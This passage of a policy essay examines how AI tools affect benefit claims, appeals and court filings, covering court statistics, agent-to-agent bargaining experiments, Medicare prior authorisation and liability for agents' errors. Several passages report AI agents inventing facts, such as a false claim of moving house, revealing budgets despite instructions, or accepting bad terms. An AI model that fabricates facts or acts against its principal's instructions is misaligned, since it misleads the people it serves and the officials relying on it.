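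People attributed 87% of the cases to a language model producing sophisticated legal text cheaply. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. The simple model of appeals leaves out the added length because it includes only the number of appeals. In Germany's social courts, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Someone who would have appealed anyway can now send far more text at no extra cost, and a judge still has to read it.

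Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services where a successful request is worth a lot of money and a complicated procedure once deterred people from filing. In the model, these services have a high B and, until recently, had a high c. Court claims and tax returns fit this description well. Of the 84 cases, 19 came from justice and legal services and nine from benefits and social protection.

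Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures such as guidance on using AI. They introduced their own AI tools in 25% of cases, made requests harder to submit in 17%, and redesigned part of the service in 15%. The study describes the strain so far as moderate. It did not measure whether any of these responses worked.

### More people without lawyers in American courts

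There are much better figures for federal courts in the United States, although most of their cases don't concern benefits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases for almost two decades, then 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. They were involved in 41,490 new cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

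Each case also generates more work. Courts record every motion, response, order and hearing date as a docket entry. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than such cases did before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, and the rest of the increase came from a near doubling in the number of cases. Entries also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers.

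To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and relatively few by self-represented people, so 18% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI, which may well be higher.

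Benefit cases seem to be an exception to the surge. Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar overall increase, but the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points. Shah and Levy's conclusion lists benefit appeals among the categories with the largest increases. That is hard to reconcile with Cohen-Sasson's figures, or with their own results, which group Social Security reviews with other complex cases where the self-represented share barely changed.

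One possible reason is that the plaintiff in such a case has to persuade the judge that there is a legal error in an existing record, which is harder for a chatbot to help with than telling a story from the beginning. Social Security claimants also have to go through the agency's own review and hearings before they can sue, so a surge in easily filed challenges might appear at those earlier stages, which neither study covers.

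### Did AI cause the increase?

ChatGPT became available across the United States all at once, so there are no courts without it to use as a comparison. Shah and Levy say they have not measured a causal effect, but they argue that the pattern is hard to explain without AI. The increase in self-represented cases is concentrated where most of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened, such as in civil rights and consumer credit disputes, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. All but six states also had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

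Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that hardship could explain the figures at least as well as AI. Filings began to recover in 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt and missed payments rose afterward. People who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer, and the "simple" cases in which self-representation grew are the kind that poorer people tend to have. The largest jump came in 2025, when the federal government was cutting back the agencies that used to sue companies on the public's behalf. The response also criticizes the use of AI detectors, which can wrongly flag people who write English as a second language.

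Debt probably doesn't explain the increase, because people who fall behind on their debts usually end up as defendants. Almost all of the increase is in people who bring cases, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The retreat of federal enforcement may explain some of the jump in 2025, but not the rise from 11.4% to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the new administration took office. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, so false positives are unlikely to account for the later trend, though it may miss AI text that people have edited.

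Still, someone who drafts a complaint with a chatbot might have filed it anyway. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes this point in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, and says nobody has yet established whether AI is bringing cases to court that would not otherwise have been filed. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the increase and hardship for another part, but the published figures don't separate the two.

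### Do the new cases succeed?

In the worked example, the success rate falls from 70% to 16% when everyone appeals. Outcomes in the federal courts have changed far less. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. These figures leave out slower cases, which may turn out differently.

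Cohen-Sasson compared recent complaints with one another and found a less encouraging pattern. The study scored complaints from people without lawyers on three features typical of AI writing: even sentence lengths, certain words common in AI text and a varied vocabulary. Among completed cases where the complaint wasn't written on a court form, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also ended earlier, although their complaints looked more professional and contained about a third more legal citations for their length. The people who filed them won slightly less often too, but so few cases reached a judgment that this difference could easily be chance.

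The two studies can both be right. Cohen-Sasson estimates that AI accounts for about one in seven of these complaints. If the dismissal rate for that seventh is 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which is too little to stand out in Shah and Levy's data.

The reason flagged complaints do worse is less clear. Easier drafting may attract weaker claims, as the appeals model predicts, and a chatbot that agrees with its users may make a weak claim seem strong to them. A chatbot may also weaken a good claim by adding citations where the judge needs facts. The study can't separate these explanations. Its flag also measures writing style, so some flagged complaints will come from people who simply write that way.

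Law360 Pulse describes an Ohio case in which AI seems to have spoiled a claim. A woman without a lawyer filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which the opposing lawyer, James Tyminski, believes she wrote with AI. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer, and since his firm was defending the case, he had no obvious reason to overrate her claim. If he is right, AI made filing easier for her but reduced her chance of winning.

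Nan Zhong had a better experience. He asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to help him sue several universities that had rejected his son, and none took the case. He and his son then drafted the lawsuits with AI, and by August 2026 they had partly defeated an attempt to have one of the lawsuits dismissed. Zhong is a software engineering manager at Google, so he is not typical of people who can't get a lawyer.

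Cohen-Sasson's figures on who files suggest a similar pattern. About 79% of AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints, so a few serial litigants cannot account for the AI-flagged ones. But the share of self-represented people who obtained a waiver of the $405 filing fee, available to those who can't afford it, fell from 42% to 36%. Given the growth in filings, this implies that cases with a waiver rose by roughly 30% and cases without one by roughly 70%. Easier drafting seems to have helped some poor people, but it has coincided with a larger increase in filings by people who could pay.

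### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts are a closer match for benefit appeals, because disputes with jobcentres make up much of their work. Someone who disagrees with a jobcentre's decision first lodges an objection and can then sue. A claimant who can't wait for a judgment, perhaps because her rent is due, can also ask for a temporary order. Benefit claimants pay no court fee, so the main obstacles have always been a lack of knowledge, time and nerve.

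From January to July 2026, objections to jobcentre decisions were 31% higher than a year before, lawsuits were 19% higher, and urgent applications were 125% higher, according to Sell. Reports covering other courts or periods give lower figures for urgent applications. For example, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026) gives an increase of almost 60% for the state of Baden-Württemberg.

Judges widely blame AI for rising caseloads. The president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned in an interview that the mass of AI-assisted urgent cases could block the justice system (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). Schmitz and colleagues report that some courts have attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI, and add that there is no evidence that the claimants have become more likely to win.

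Other explanations are plausible. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) records an increase from 6,636 cases to 7,653 in 2025 and attributes the growing workload to AI, changes to benefit law and the state of the economy. The expert report behind Sell's figures suggests that people on low incomes are under more financial pressure. Sanktionsfrei, an advocacy group that helped publish those figures, says jobcentres have become harsher. According to a Bundestag document, members of parliament asked whether other branches of the courts were also receiving more AI-written submissions, and the federal government replied that it had no concrete findings of an increase.

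Either explanation could account for the large difference between urgent applications and ordinary lawsuits. A chatbot may routinely suggest an urgent application to people who would otherwise never have heard of one. But people who have run out of money need an urgent order far more than a judgment next year. Someone would have to read a sample of the applications to find out which explanation matters more.

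The recent increase follows a long decline. New cases at the social courts fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a large German welfare association, which blames poor service and court closures for discouraging people. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows the same pattern in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. Its social courts received 66,308 lawsuits in 2025, 9% more than in 2024 but 15% fewer than in 2017, before a wave of disputes between hospitals and health insurers inflated the numbers for two years. The courts have therefore handled more ordinary lawsuits in the past than they do now. The surge in urgent applications may be harder to handle, because judges can't put those off.

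So far, the effect on waiting times is mixed. The social court in Duisburg thinks AI was largely responsible for a sharp rise in urgent cases in late 2025. Yet Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that the court's backlog grew by only 4.4% and that the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Across North Rhine-Westphalia, the backlog of lawsuits had been shrinking since 2021 but grew by about 4% in 2025. More than a third of that reversal came from courts completing fewer lawsuits than the year before, and the rest came from an increase in new lawsuits. Perhaps judges had to put ordinary lawsuits aside to deal with urgent applications.

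Waits could still lengthen. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a judges' association, points out that courts must examine AI-written submissions as carefully as any others. According to taz, the justice ministers of the German states called in November 2026 for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a fee. The judges' association had instead suggested an online service to help people file.

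### Unheard claims or weak ones?

Many German claimants with valid complaints probably used to stay silent. According to Sell, about half of the successful objections in 2025 succeeded mainly because of an error or omission by the jobcentre. Help with finding such errors is scarce. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, and the state's legal advice scheme pays a lawyer €42 for advising a client and €102 for handling an objection. Few lawyers can afford to read a long benefit file for that money. A claimant who uses a chatbot to find a miscalculated housing allowance may otherwise have had no help.

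But many challenges fail even when people make the effort to sue. In 2025, 8,565 main cases at Saxony's three social courts ended without a ruling. Figures from Medienservice Sachsen show that agencies conceded 1,403 of them, about one in six, and settled another 576. Claimants withdrew 5,643, about two-thirds. Some probably learned from the judge or the file that they would lose, and others may have run out of patience. AI has so far helped people much more with starting a case than with keeping it going.

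The American figures give a rough idea of how the benefits and the strain might combine. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by mid-2025. Over the same period, early dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, or about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. A settlement does not prove that the claim was good, but it usually means that the person got something. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on how much work each dismissal creates for the court and how long it delays everyone else.

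German success rates for 2026 would be a better test. Suppose the 31% increase in objections continues for the whole year. If the additional objections succeed as often as the earlier ones, the success rate will stay between a quarter and a third, and jobcentres will correct roughly 40,000 to 50,000 more decisions than in 2025. If none of the additional objections succeed, the number of corrections will stay the same and the success rate will fall to between 19% and 25%. A steady rate would be strong evidence that easier filing is revealing real mistakes. A falling rate would be harder to interpret, because people could be sending weaker claims or caseworkers could be missing good ones in hundred-page letters.

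## What changes when the citizen's agent deals with the agency's agent?

A jobcentre that receives a hundred-page objection has good reason to let software read it first. If one AI agent writes the objection and another reads it, the two together may create problems, and some advantages, that neither would create alone. There are no documented exchanges of this kind over benefit claims, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on hiring, shopping and bargaining. The nearest real case is American health insurance.

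### Longer claims and automated summaries

Suppose a team of caseworkers has 1,000 minutes a week to read 100 claims and gives every page equal attention. If everyone sends five pages, each claimant gets ten minutes. If one claimant's agent sends 20 pages and the rest still send five, that claimant gets almost 39 minutes. But once every agent sends 20 pages, each claimant gets ten minutes again, and the staff have to read four times as fast.

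*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) calls this "congested bureaucracy". Each person gains by taking more of the officials' attention, but the whole service slows down when everyone does.

The agency may respond by having an AI agent summarise each claim under the official criteria, which gives an advantage to claimants who write for the summary. A woman with severe arthritis who writes her own letter about the buttons she can't fasten gets one entry. Her neighbour has milder arthritis, but his agent covers every activity on the form, so he gets an entry for each. Caseworkers soon find that almost everyone seems to qualify, so they ask for more detail, which makes the next letters longer.

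The first half of this spiral has already happened in some of the services that Schmitz and colleagues studied, where requests grew longer and public bodies introduced AI tools. We do not know whether claimants have begun writing for those tools, but hiring experiments suggest that doing so could work. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven AI models write cover letters and nine models score them. They traced the scorers' preferences largely to features such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, which a writer can adjust without changing any facts. Some people will also try to manipulate the reading system outright.

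### What a well-written letter no longer shows

Caseworkers could once assume that someone had spent an evening writing a long, orderly letter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that institutions treat coherence, style and length as rough signs of how much a person knows and cares. An AI agent can produce all three with almost no effort from the citizen, so they no longer show how much the citizen knows or cares, even if every letter is honest.

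A man who writes his own request for a hardship payment might send two misspelt paragraphs saying that he has sold his tools to pay for heating. If his agent writes it, the agency might get a polished page about "significant financial difficulty", much like 500 others that week. The page may not mention that he sold his tools, and if it does, the caseworker can't tell whether the agent made that up.

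The best evidence for this mechanism comes from the labour market. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread AI use destroyed most of the information in written applications and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result. Benefit claims are different because a well-written letter was never evidence that its writer was ill, whereas a good cover letter may show that someone would be a good copywriter. Fluency mainly helped educated people, so losing it as a signal could make decisions fairer. But if agencies replace it with demands for more certificates or harder forms, the people who struggled to write a letter may struggle with those too.

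Agencies may be able to identify the AI-written letters. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. But a caseworker who knew that AI wrote the letter would still not know whether the man had sold his tools.

A reasoned refusal from the agency is also weaker evidence than it used to be that an official thought about the case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use "unauditable authority" to describe AI decisions that are too numerous to review one by one, whose stated reasons nobody can verify, and whose workings may be protected by contracts or trade secrets. The two agents could then spend weeks arguing over a stated lack of evidence when a hidden instruction had decided the case. The paper is a working draft that argues from theory and examples, and it does not measure how often any of this happens.

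### Do AI readers prefer AI writing?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour text written by language models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between a human and an AI version of each item. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. A small group of research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what.

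| Author of the AI version | Item | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

The AI versions might have been better, so the difference between the models' choices and people's choices matters more than the models' choices alone. This difference is large for products and modest or absent for the other types of item. The human comparison is also weak because it relied on only 13 human assistants, with six for each type of item.

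A claimant may not need to use the same AI as the agency, because models seem to share a preference for AI-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found that models chose their own text only about two percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, which could be chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares that the question affects its business, but the data are public.

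Hiring studies don't necessarily contradict this. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found, according to Pagan and colleagues, that models chose résumés they had written over human ones 67% to 82% of the time. The same result would appear if models favored AI writing in general, whichever model wrote it, because the alternative was usually a human text.

All five of Laurito and colleagues' models are now old. Pagan and colleagues used newer ones and found smaller effects when scorers had facts about the candidate. On a ten-point scale, the most favoured AI writer gained 0.45 points when scorers saw only the cover letter and 0.12 when they also saw the CV. In the worst pairing of models, about two in every 25 strong candidates lost to weaker ones because of the AI they had used. Small models that run free on a laptop ranked last with or without the CV. The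 experiment included no human-written letters, so it can't show whether newer models still disadvantage people who write their own.

In a benefits office, such a preference would matter most in borderline cases. Suppose an agency accepts any explanation for a missed appointment that its AI agent scores at 0.6 or more, and AI prose adds 0.05 to the score. A man whose own explanation scores 0.57 would lose his benefit, although the same facts in his agent's words would have scored 0.62. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this kind of penalty a "gate tax". Nobody seems to have tested for the penalty with real benefit letters. Pagan and colleagues' results suggest that it would be smaller if the agency's agent scored the whole file instead of the letter alone, although one of their nine scorers became much more sensitive to the writer when it was also given the CV.

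### Two agents with the same misreading

Having a citizen's agent check an agency's decision helps only if that agent can reach a different answer. Suppose a woman receives £900 in back pay after a dispute with her employer, and the benefit rules count it as income in the months she earned it. The language model behind the agency's agent wrongly counts it all in the month it arrived, and her benefit stops. She asks her own agent to check the decision, but it runs on the same model, makes the same mistake and tells her the decision is correct.

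Suppose the citizen's agent and the agency's agent each misread 10% of 10,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in about 100 cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong in 1,000. For agents from different companies, the number would probably fall in between, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

Nobody has measured the overlap in benefit cases. An experiment by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin also reanalysed, comes fairly close. In it, older models received a question and two passages, one from an outside source and one written by a model. They favoured the model-written passage more when they had written it themselves, and almost as much more when a model from the same family had. Żatuchin suggests that such a passage repeats what the model has already learned. If so, an agency's agent might easily accept a false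 statement from a citizen's agent that has learned the same things.

Agreement can also be a good sign. Żatuchin cites research in which strong models favoured their own answers on checkable questions mostly because those answers were right. The danger is greatest with rules that models commonly get wrong, and a claimant can't easily tell which rules those are.

### A better agent on the other side

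*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of inequality: whether people have an AI agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. Well-off people could use premium agents to get more from public services, and people without any agent could fall behind if agencies design their services around agents.

Bargaining experiments show that people with weaker AI agents can get worse deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI buyers and sellers haggled over cars, electronics and property. A weak buyer facing a strong seller paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, and a weak seller facing a strong buyer earned 7% to 14% less. The models are old, but the pattern reappeared with newer ones in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. For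 the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and the stronger model in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. A claimant with a weak agent might therefore never think to complain, and giving it firmer instructions might not get her a better result.

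Most benefit decisions are not negotiated. If the rules entitle someone to £90 a week, a better agent should not get them £95, although it might find an argument or document that a worse one would miss. The experiments apply more directly to debt repayment. For example, a woman might owe £1,200 and be able to afford £30 a month. The agency's agent proposes £100, and hers settles for £70.

Several findings make this plausible. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that AI agents could work out what the other side wanted, but their agreements mostly followed the opening figures. Zhu and colleagues' AI buyers bargained less when they had more money, and some revealed their budget despite instructions not to. If the woman tells her agent that she has £75 left after paying her bills, it may treat that money as available. She also can't take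 her debt to a different agency, and in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), AI buyers consistently did worse against a monopoly.

The agency won't always have the better agent. The unemployment adjudicators in Colorado's trial had only a small model, while a claimant could have used a much stronger one at home. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) questions whether unequal agents would be worse than existing inequalities. Most PIP claimants argue their case with little or no professional help, so even a mediocre agent could leave them better off.

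### Errors that no person notices

Some mistakes may never become disputes. In another invented case, a council's records still list a lodger who has moved out of a woman's flat, so the council's agent proposes to cut her housing support by £12 a week. Her agent, which she has told to keep her benefits running, finds an old email about the lodger and agrees to the cut. She loses £624 a year. The council's records show that she agreed, and she doesn't know there is a decision to appeal.

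Agents in Project Deal traded without asking their owners to approve anything, though Anthropic says people should not use them this way in practice. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a claim that it had been busy moving into a new home. These mistakes were harmless, but an invented change of address in a benefit claim could stop a payment.

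AI agents may also agree too readily. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply contracts, they made a deal in 99.4% of cases when the seller went first. That is excellent in a market, where most deals help both sides, but worrying if the agency is demanding money the claimant doesn't owe. Agents may also haggle for too long. Some of Zhu and colleagues' agents continued until they reached the 30-round limit, and a claimant whose agent did that could miss the deadline for an internal review.

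These experiments show that agents can accept bad terms and invent facts. Nobody knows how often that would happen in benefit cases, or how often people would catch it. Both will be hard to find out, because people don't complain about errors they haven't seen. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of complaints might even conclude that its decisions had improved.

### What two agents could do better

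The same technology could prevent many ordinary failures. DWP has refused PIP claims because the form came back late, before anyone considered the claimant's health. A citizen's agent could track the deadline and collect the evidence, and an agency's agent could check the form on arrival and ask about anything missing. If a bank statement lacked its second page, the claimant could send it that afternoon instead of learning about it from a refusal weeks later. There is good evidence that help with applying works, but that help came from people, and the AI agents that Propel tested often guessed when they should have asked.

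After a benefit is awarded, a citizen's agent could keep checking whether the award is still correct. A cleaner whose hours change every month may qualify for extra help in March and be overpaid in April. Her agent could claim the extra help and report the overpayment before it grew into a debt. This would have particularly helped Dutch parents, whose childcare benefit depended on an estimate of their income. Sharp and colleagues suggest that publicly provided agents could pursue people's entitlements for them, reducing burdens that fall most heavily on people with low incomes. But models still make mistakes about benefit rules, so frequent checks would also produce frequent false alarms.

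Exchanging evidence is the benefit with the most direct experimental support. In Project Deal, agents searched more than 500 listings, found matches and agreed on 186 trades in ordinary language, without a special protocol. Requesting and sending a receipt is simpler than that. The Dutch benefits office sometimes refused a parent over a missing document it had never asked for. An agency's agent could name the missing document at once, and the parent's agent could search her bank records for proof of payment. She would have to give it access to those records, which some people will reasonably refuse.

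Agents could also make it normal to contest a refusal, which would help people like those in Michigan who had a good case but never appealed. With an agent on each side, the objection could be short. The agents could identify the one fact in dispute, such as whether the woman worked in the second week of May, and give a caseworker the payslip and the employer's record for that week. The caseworker would then have time to consider the one question that needs judgement. No published trial has tested this with benefit claims. The agents would also have to leave disagreements for a person to settle, whereas those in the supply-contract simulation almost always reached a deal.

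### The nearest real case: American health insurance

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before giving a treatment. Insurers increasingly use AI to review these requests, and patients can use a chatbot to draft an appeal. Kaizen Automation, a software vendor, cites a Senate investigation which found that Humana, a large private insurer, refused requests for post-hospital care at more than 16 times its overall refusal rate while insurers were introducing AI tools. This figure compares different kinds of care, so it doesn't show that AI caused the refusals.

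Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, is a closer parallel to a benefits agency. It has traditionally required prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which extended the requirement to more than a dozen other procedures. Private companies review the requests and can use AI, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A clinician must review every refusal. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials say prior authorisation can reduce fraud and costs, but doctors and patients complain of errors and red tape.

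The first outcome figures come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first and a physician's review raised the rate to 84%, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. These figures imply that physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first. The first stage may have been wrong that often, or doctors' offices may have sent missing paperwork in the meantime. In either case, many patients would have gone without treatment if the first decision had been final. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, though they cover a different mix of services.

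Delays were another problem. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises about 1,000 pages of the programme's records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The companies are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours, but EFF found that they missed this target for a significant number and left one unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports that between January and March the government confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of refusal. Some of these problems may have arisen because the programme was new, since the companies began accepting requests only on 5 January, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

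WISeR also shows why the appeal rate matters. Government auditors found that the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". According to DLA Piper (2026), the government responds that the companies have an incentive to decide correctly the first time, because it monitors refusals and can cut their pay or remove them. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but that penalty is weak when few people appeal. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands and wrongly refuses 1,000 requests. If 7% of those patients appeal and win, it keeps $93,000. If AI agents raised that share to 70%, it would keep only $30,000 and have a much stronger incentive to decide carefully.

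The comparison with benefits has limits. WISeR requests usually come from doctors' offices rather than patients. These offices have medical records, staff who know the rules and a financial interest in approval, while a benefit claimant may have none of these. Caseworkers do not normally earn a share of what they refuse. The Texas figures also cover a short period in one state. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because relatively few patients use these services.

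The published WISeR figures also cover only one side's use of AI. They don't show which requests or appeals doctors or patients wrote with AI, or whether those fared any better. Even in this field, where both sides have the tools and a strong reason to use them, nobody seems to have published data on what happens when both do.

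## Who answers for an agent's mistake?

When both sides use AI agents, either agent can make a mistake that costs someone money. No court appears to have ruled on such a case yet, so the best guide is the existing law on overpayments, representatives and official advice.

In an invented case, a self-employed hairdresser claims Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, and has to report her earnings every month. Her income is irregular, so she gives her agent access to her bank account and lets it file the figures. One salon pays her in two instalments, and the agent mistakes the second for a transfer between her own accounts. For six months it under-reports her earnings by £300 a month. DWP's agent checks that each report is complete and accepts it.

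Her benefit falls by 55p for every extra pound she earns, so she receives £165 a month too much, or £990 in all. A year later, another system compares her reports with her tax return. It sends her a demand for the £990 and offers her a £495 penalty instead of prosecution for fraud.

### Repaying the money

She will almost certainly have to repay the £990. *Dealing with UC overpayments* (Shaw, 2026), a guide for welfare advisers, explains that DWP can recover any Universal Credit overpayment, even one caused by its own mistake, as long as it has worked out the amount correctly. Some other British benefits have milder rules.

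US federal rules on food stamps (SNAP) distinguish fraud, a household's honest mistake and an agency's mistake. According to eCFR's *Claims against households*, a 2019 copy of those rules, the adults in the household are responsible for repayment in all three cases. The table shows how the same error would probably turn out under four sets of rules.

| Benefit | Her agent made the mistake | The agency's agent alone made it |
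|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | She repays | She repays unless DWP waives the debt |
| Pension Credit | She repays | She normally keeps the money |
| Housing Benefit | She repays | She keeps the money unless she could reasonably have noticed |
| SNAP | She repays | She repays unless the government reduces or cancels the debt |

In the United States, fault can still change how much a household owes. SNAP normally excludes a fifth of a household's earnings, but not when the household failed to report them on time. If the hairdresser lived in the United States and her agent left out $300 a month of her earnings, the state would count all $300, compared with $240 if the state had made the mistake.

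The state also has a financial interest in how it classifies the error. Under the 2019 rules, it keeps 35% of what it recovers for fraud, usually 20% for a household's honest mistake, and nothing for its own mistakes. At these rates, the state keeps $150 more of a recovered $1,000 if it finds fraud than if it finds that the claimant's software made an error.

In Britain, the hairdresser can appeal against the amount of the debt but not against DWP's decision to collect it. A tribunal confirmed this in 2025. She can ask DWP to waive the debt. DWP considers her finances, her health and its own conduct, among other things, but agrees only in exceptional circumstances. If it refuses, she can complain or, in a strong case, ask a court to review the decision. DWP would probably deduct up to £63.74 a month from her benefit if she is single and over 25, so repayment would take about 16 months.

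### Was it fraud, carelessness or neither?

She has a much better chance of defeating the £495 penalty, because fraud requires intent. In a 2026 food stamp case, Rhode Island's health and human services office (EOHHS) had to prove intent by "clear and convincing evidence". States can meet that standard, as in the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of U. E*, where a woman lost her food stamps for 12 months because she had said on several forms that she was unemployed when she had a job.

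The hairdresser's reports were only partly wrong, and her instructions in the chat history could show that she wanted the agent to report everything. But if the agent had asked about the second instalment and she had told it to leave the money out, the same chat history would be good evidence of fraud.

The greater risk may be that she, or her agent, accepts the penalty just to end the matter. American claimants face a similar risk. According to the State of Connecticut's *Intentional Program Violation*, officials can treat someone as having committed fraud because she signed a form giving up her right to a hearing. An AI agent told to handle official letters could sign such a form without understanding what signing gives up.

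DWP could drop the fraud allegation and still fine her £50 for carelessness. Turn2us' *Civil penalties for benefit overpayments* explains that this penalty applies to overpayments of more than £65 when someone negligently gave wrong information and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. She can appeal against the fine, but not against the decision to recover the debt.

It is harder to say whether she was negligent. MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer website, says claimants do not face a fine if the overpayment was the fault of a benefits adviser or other third party. She could argue that her agent was her adviser. DWP could reply that it was a tool, like a calculator, and that she should have checked what it filed. One missed payment in a long bank statement would be easy to forgive, but six months without looking at any reports would be harder to defend, even though many people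 will use an agent so that they don't have to look.

She could also lose money if her own agent made the opposite error and overstated her earnings. eCFR's *Restoration of lost benefits* requires states to pay back food stamps that a household lost through the state's error, but that requirement would not cover her agent's error.

### Can software be a representative?

Benefit systems already let one person act for another. In the United States, an authorised representative can apply for food stamps for a household, and may have to repay any overpayment they cause. The Missouri Department of Social Services requires staff to tell representatives which changes they must report, and normally bars people disqualified for fraud from the role. These rules depend on the representative being able to understand a duty, lose the right to act and repay money. An AI agent can't repay money, and disqualifying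 it would have little effect if the same model could be used again under another name.

A company could take the role instead. Intuit listed itself as the authorised representative when its TurboTax service faxed food stamp applications to states in 2015, according to Propel. A company that did this today might become liable for overpayments its agent caused, which gives it a good reason not to take the role.

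Propel distinguishes three kinds of helper. Assisters explain the programme and help prepare the application, but have no legal liability. Preparers, such as paid tax preparers, are accountable for what they submit. Representatives act in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk. Propel recommends treating AI agents as assisters because software cannot be liable under American law. Propel would also require that users see any legal statement before they accept it and can review every answer that could affect their benefit.

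Those conditions would have given the hairdresser a chance to catch the mistake. But an agent that decides which payments are income and files a figure every month does the work of a preparer with the liability of an assister. This arrangement suits companies that build benefit tools, including Propel, more than it suits the user, because she carries the risk of work she has handed over.

In Britain, handing over the work would not help her much either. DWP's staff guidance, *Overpayments*, treats wrong details from a claimant "or their representative" the same way, whether or not the mistake was deliberate. An exception makes a third party who misrepresented the facts repay the money in the claimant's place, but it covers only housing costs.

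### When the agency gives the wrong answer

Suppose the hairdresser had asked the government's own chatbot whether the second instalment counted as income, and the answer had been no. She would have a stronger moral claim to keep the money, but the law might not recognise that claim.

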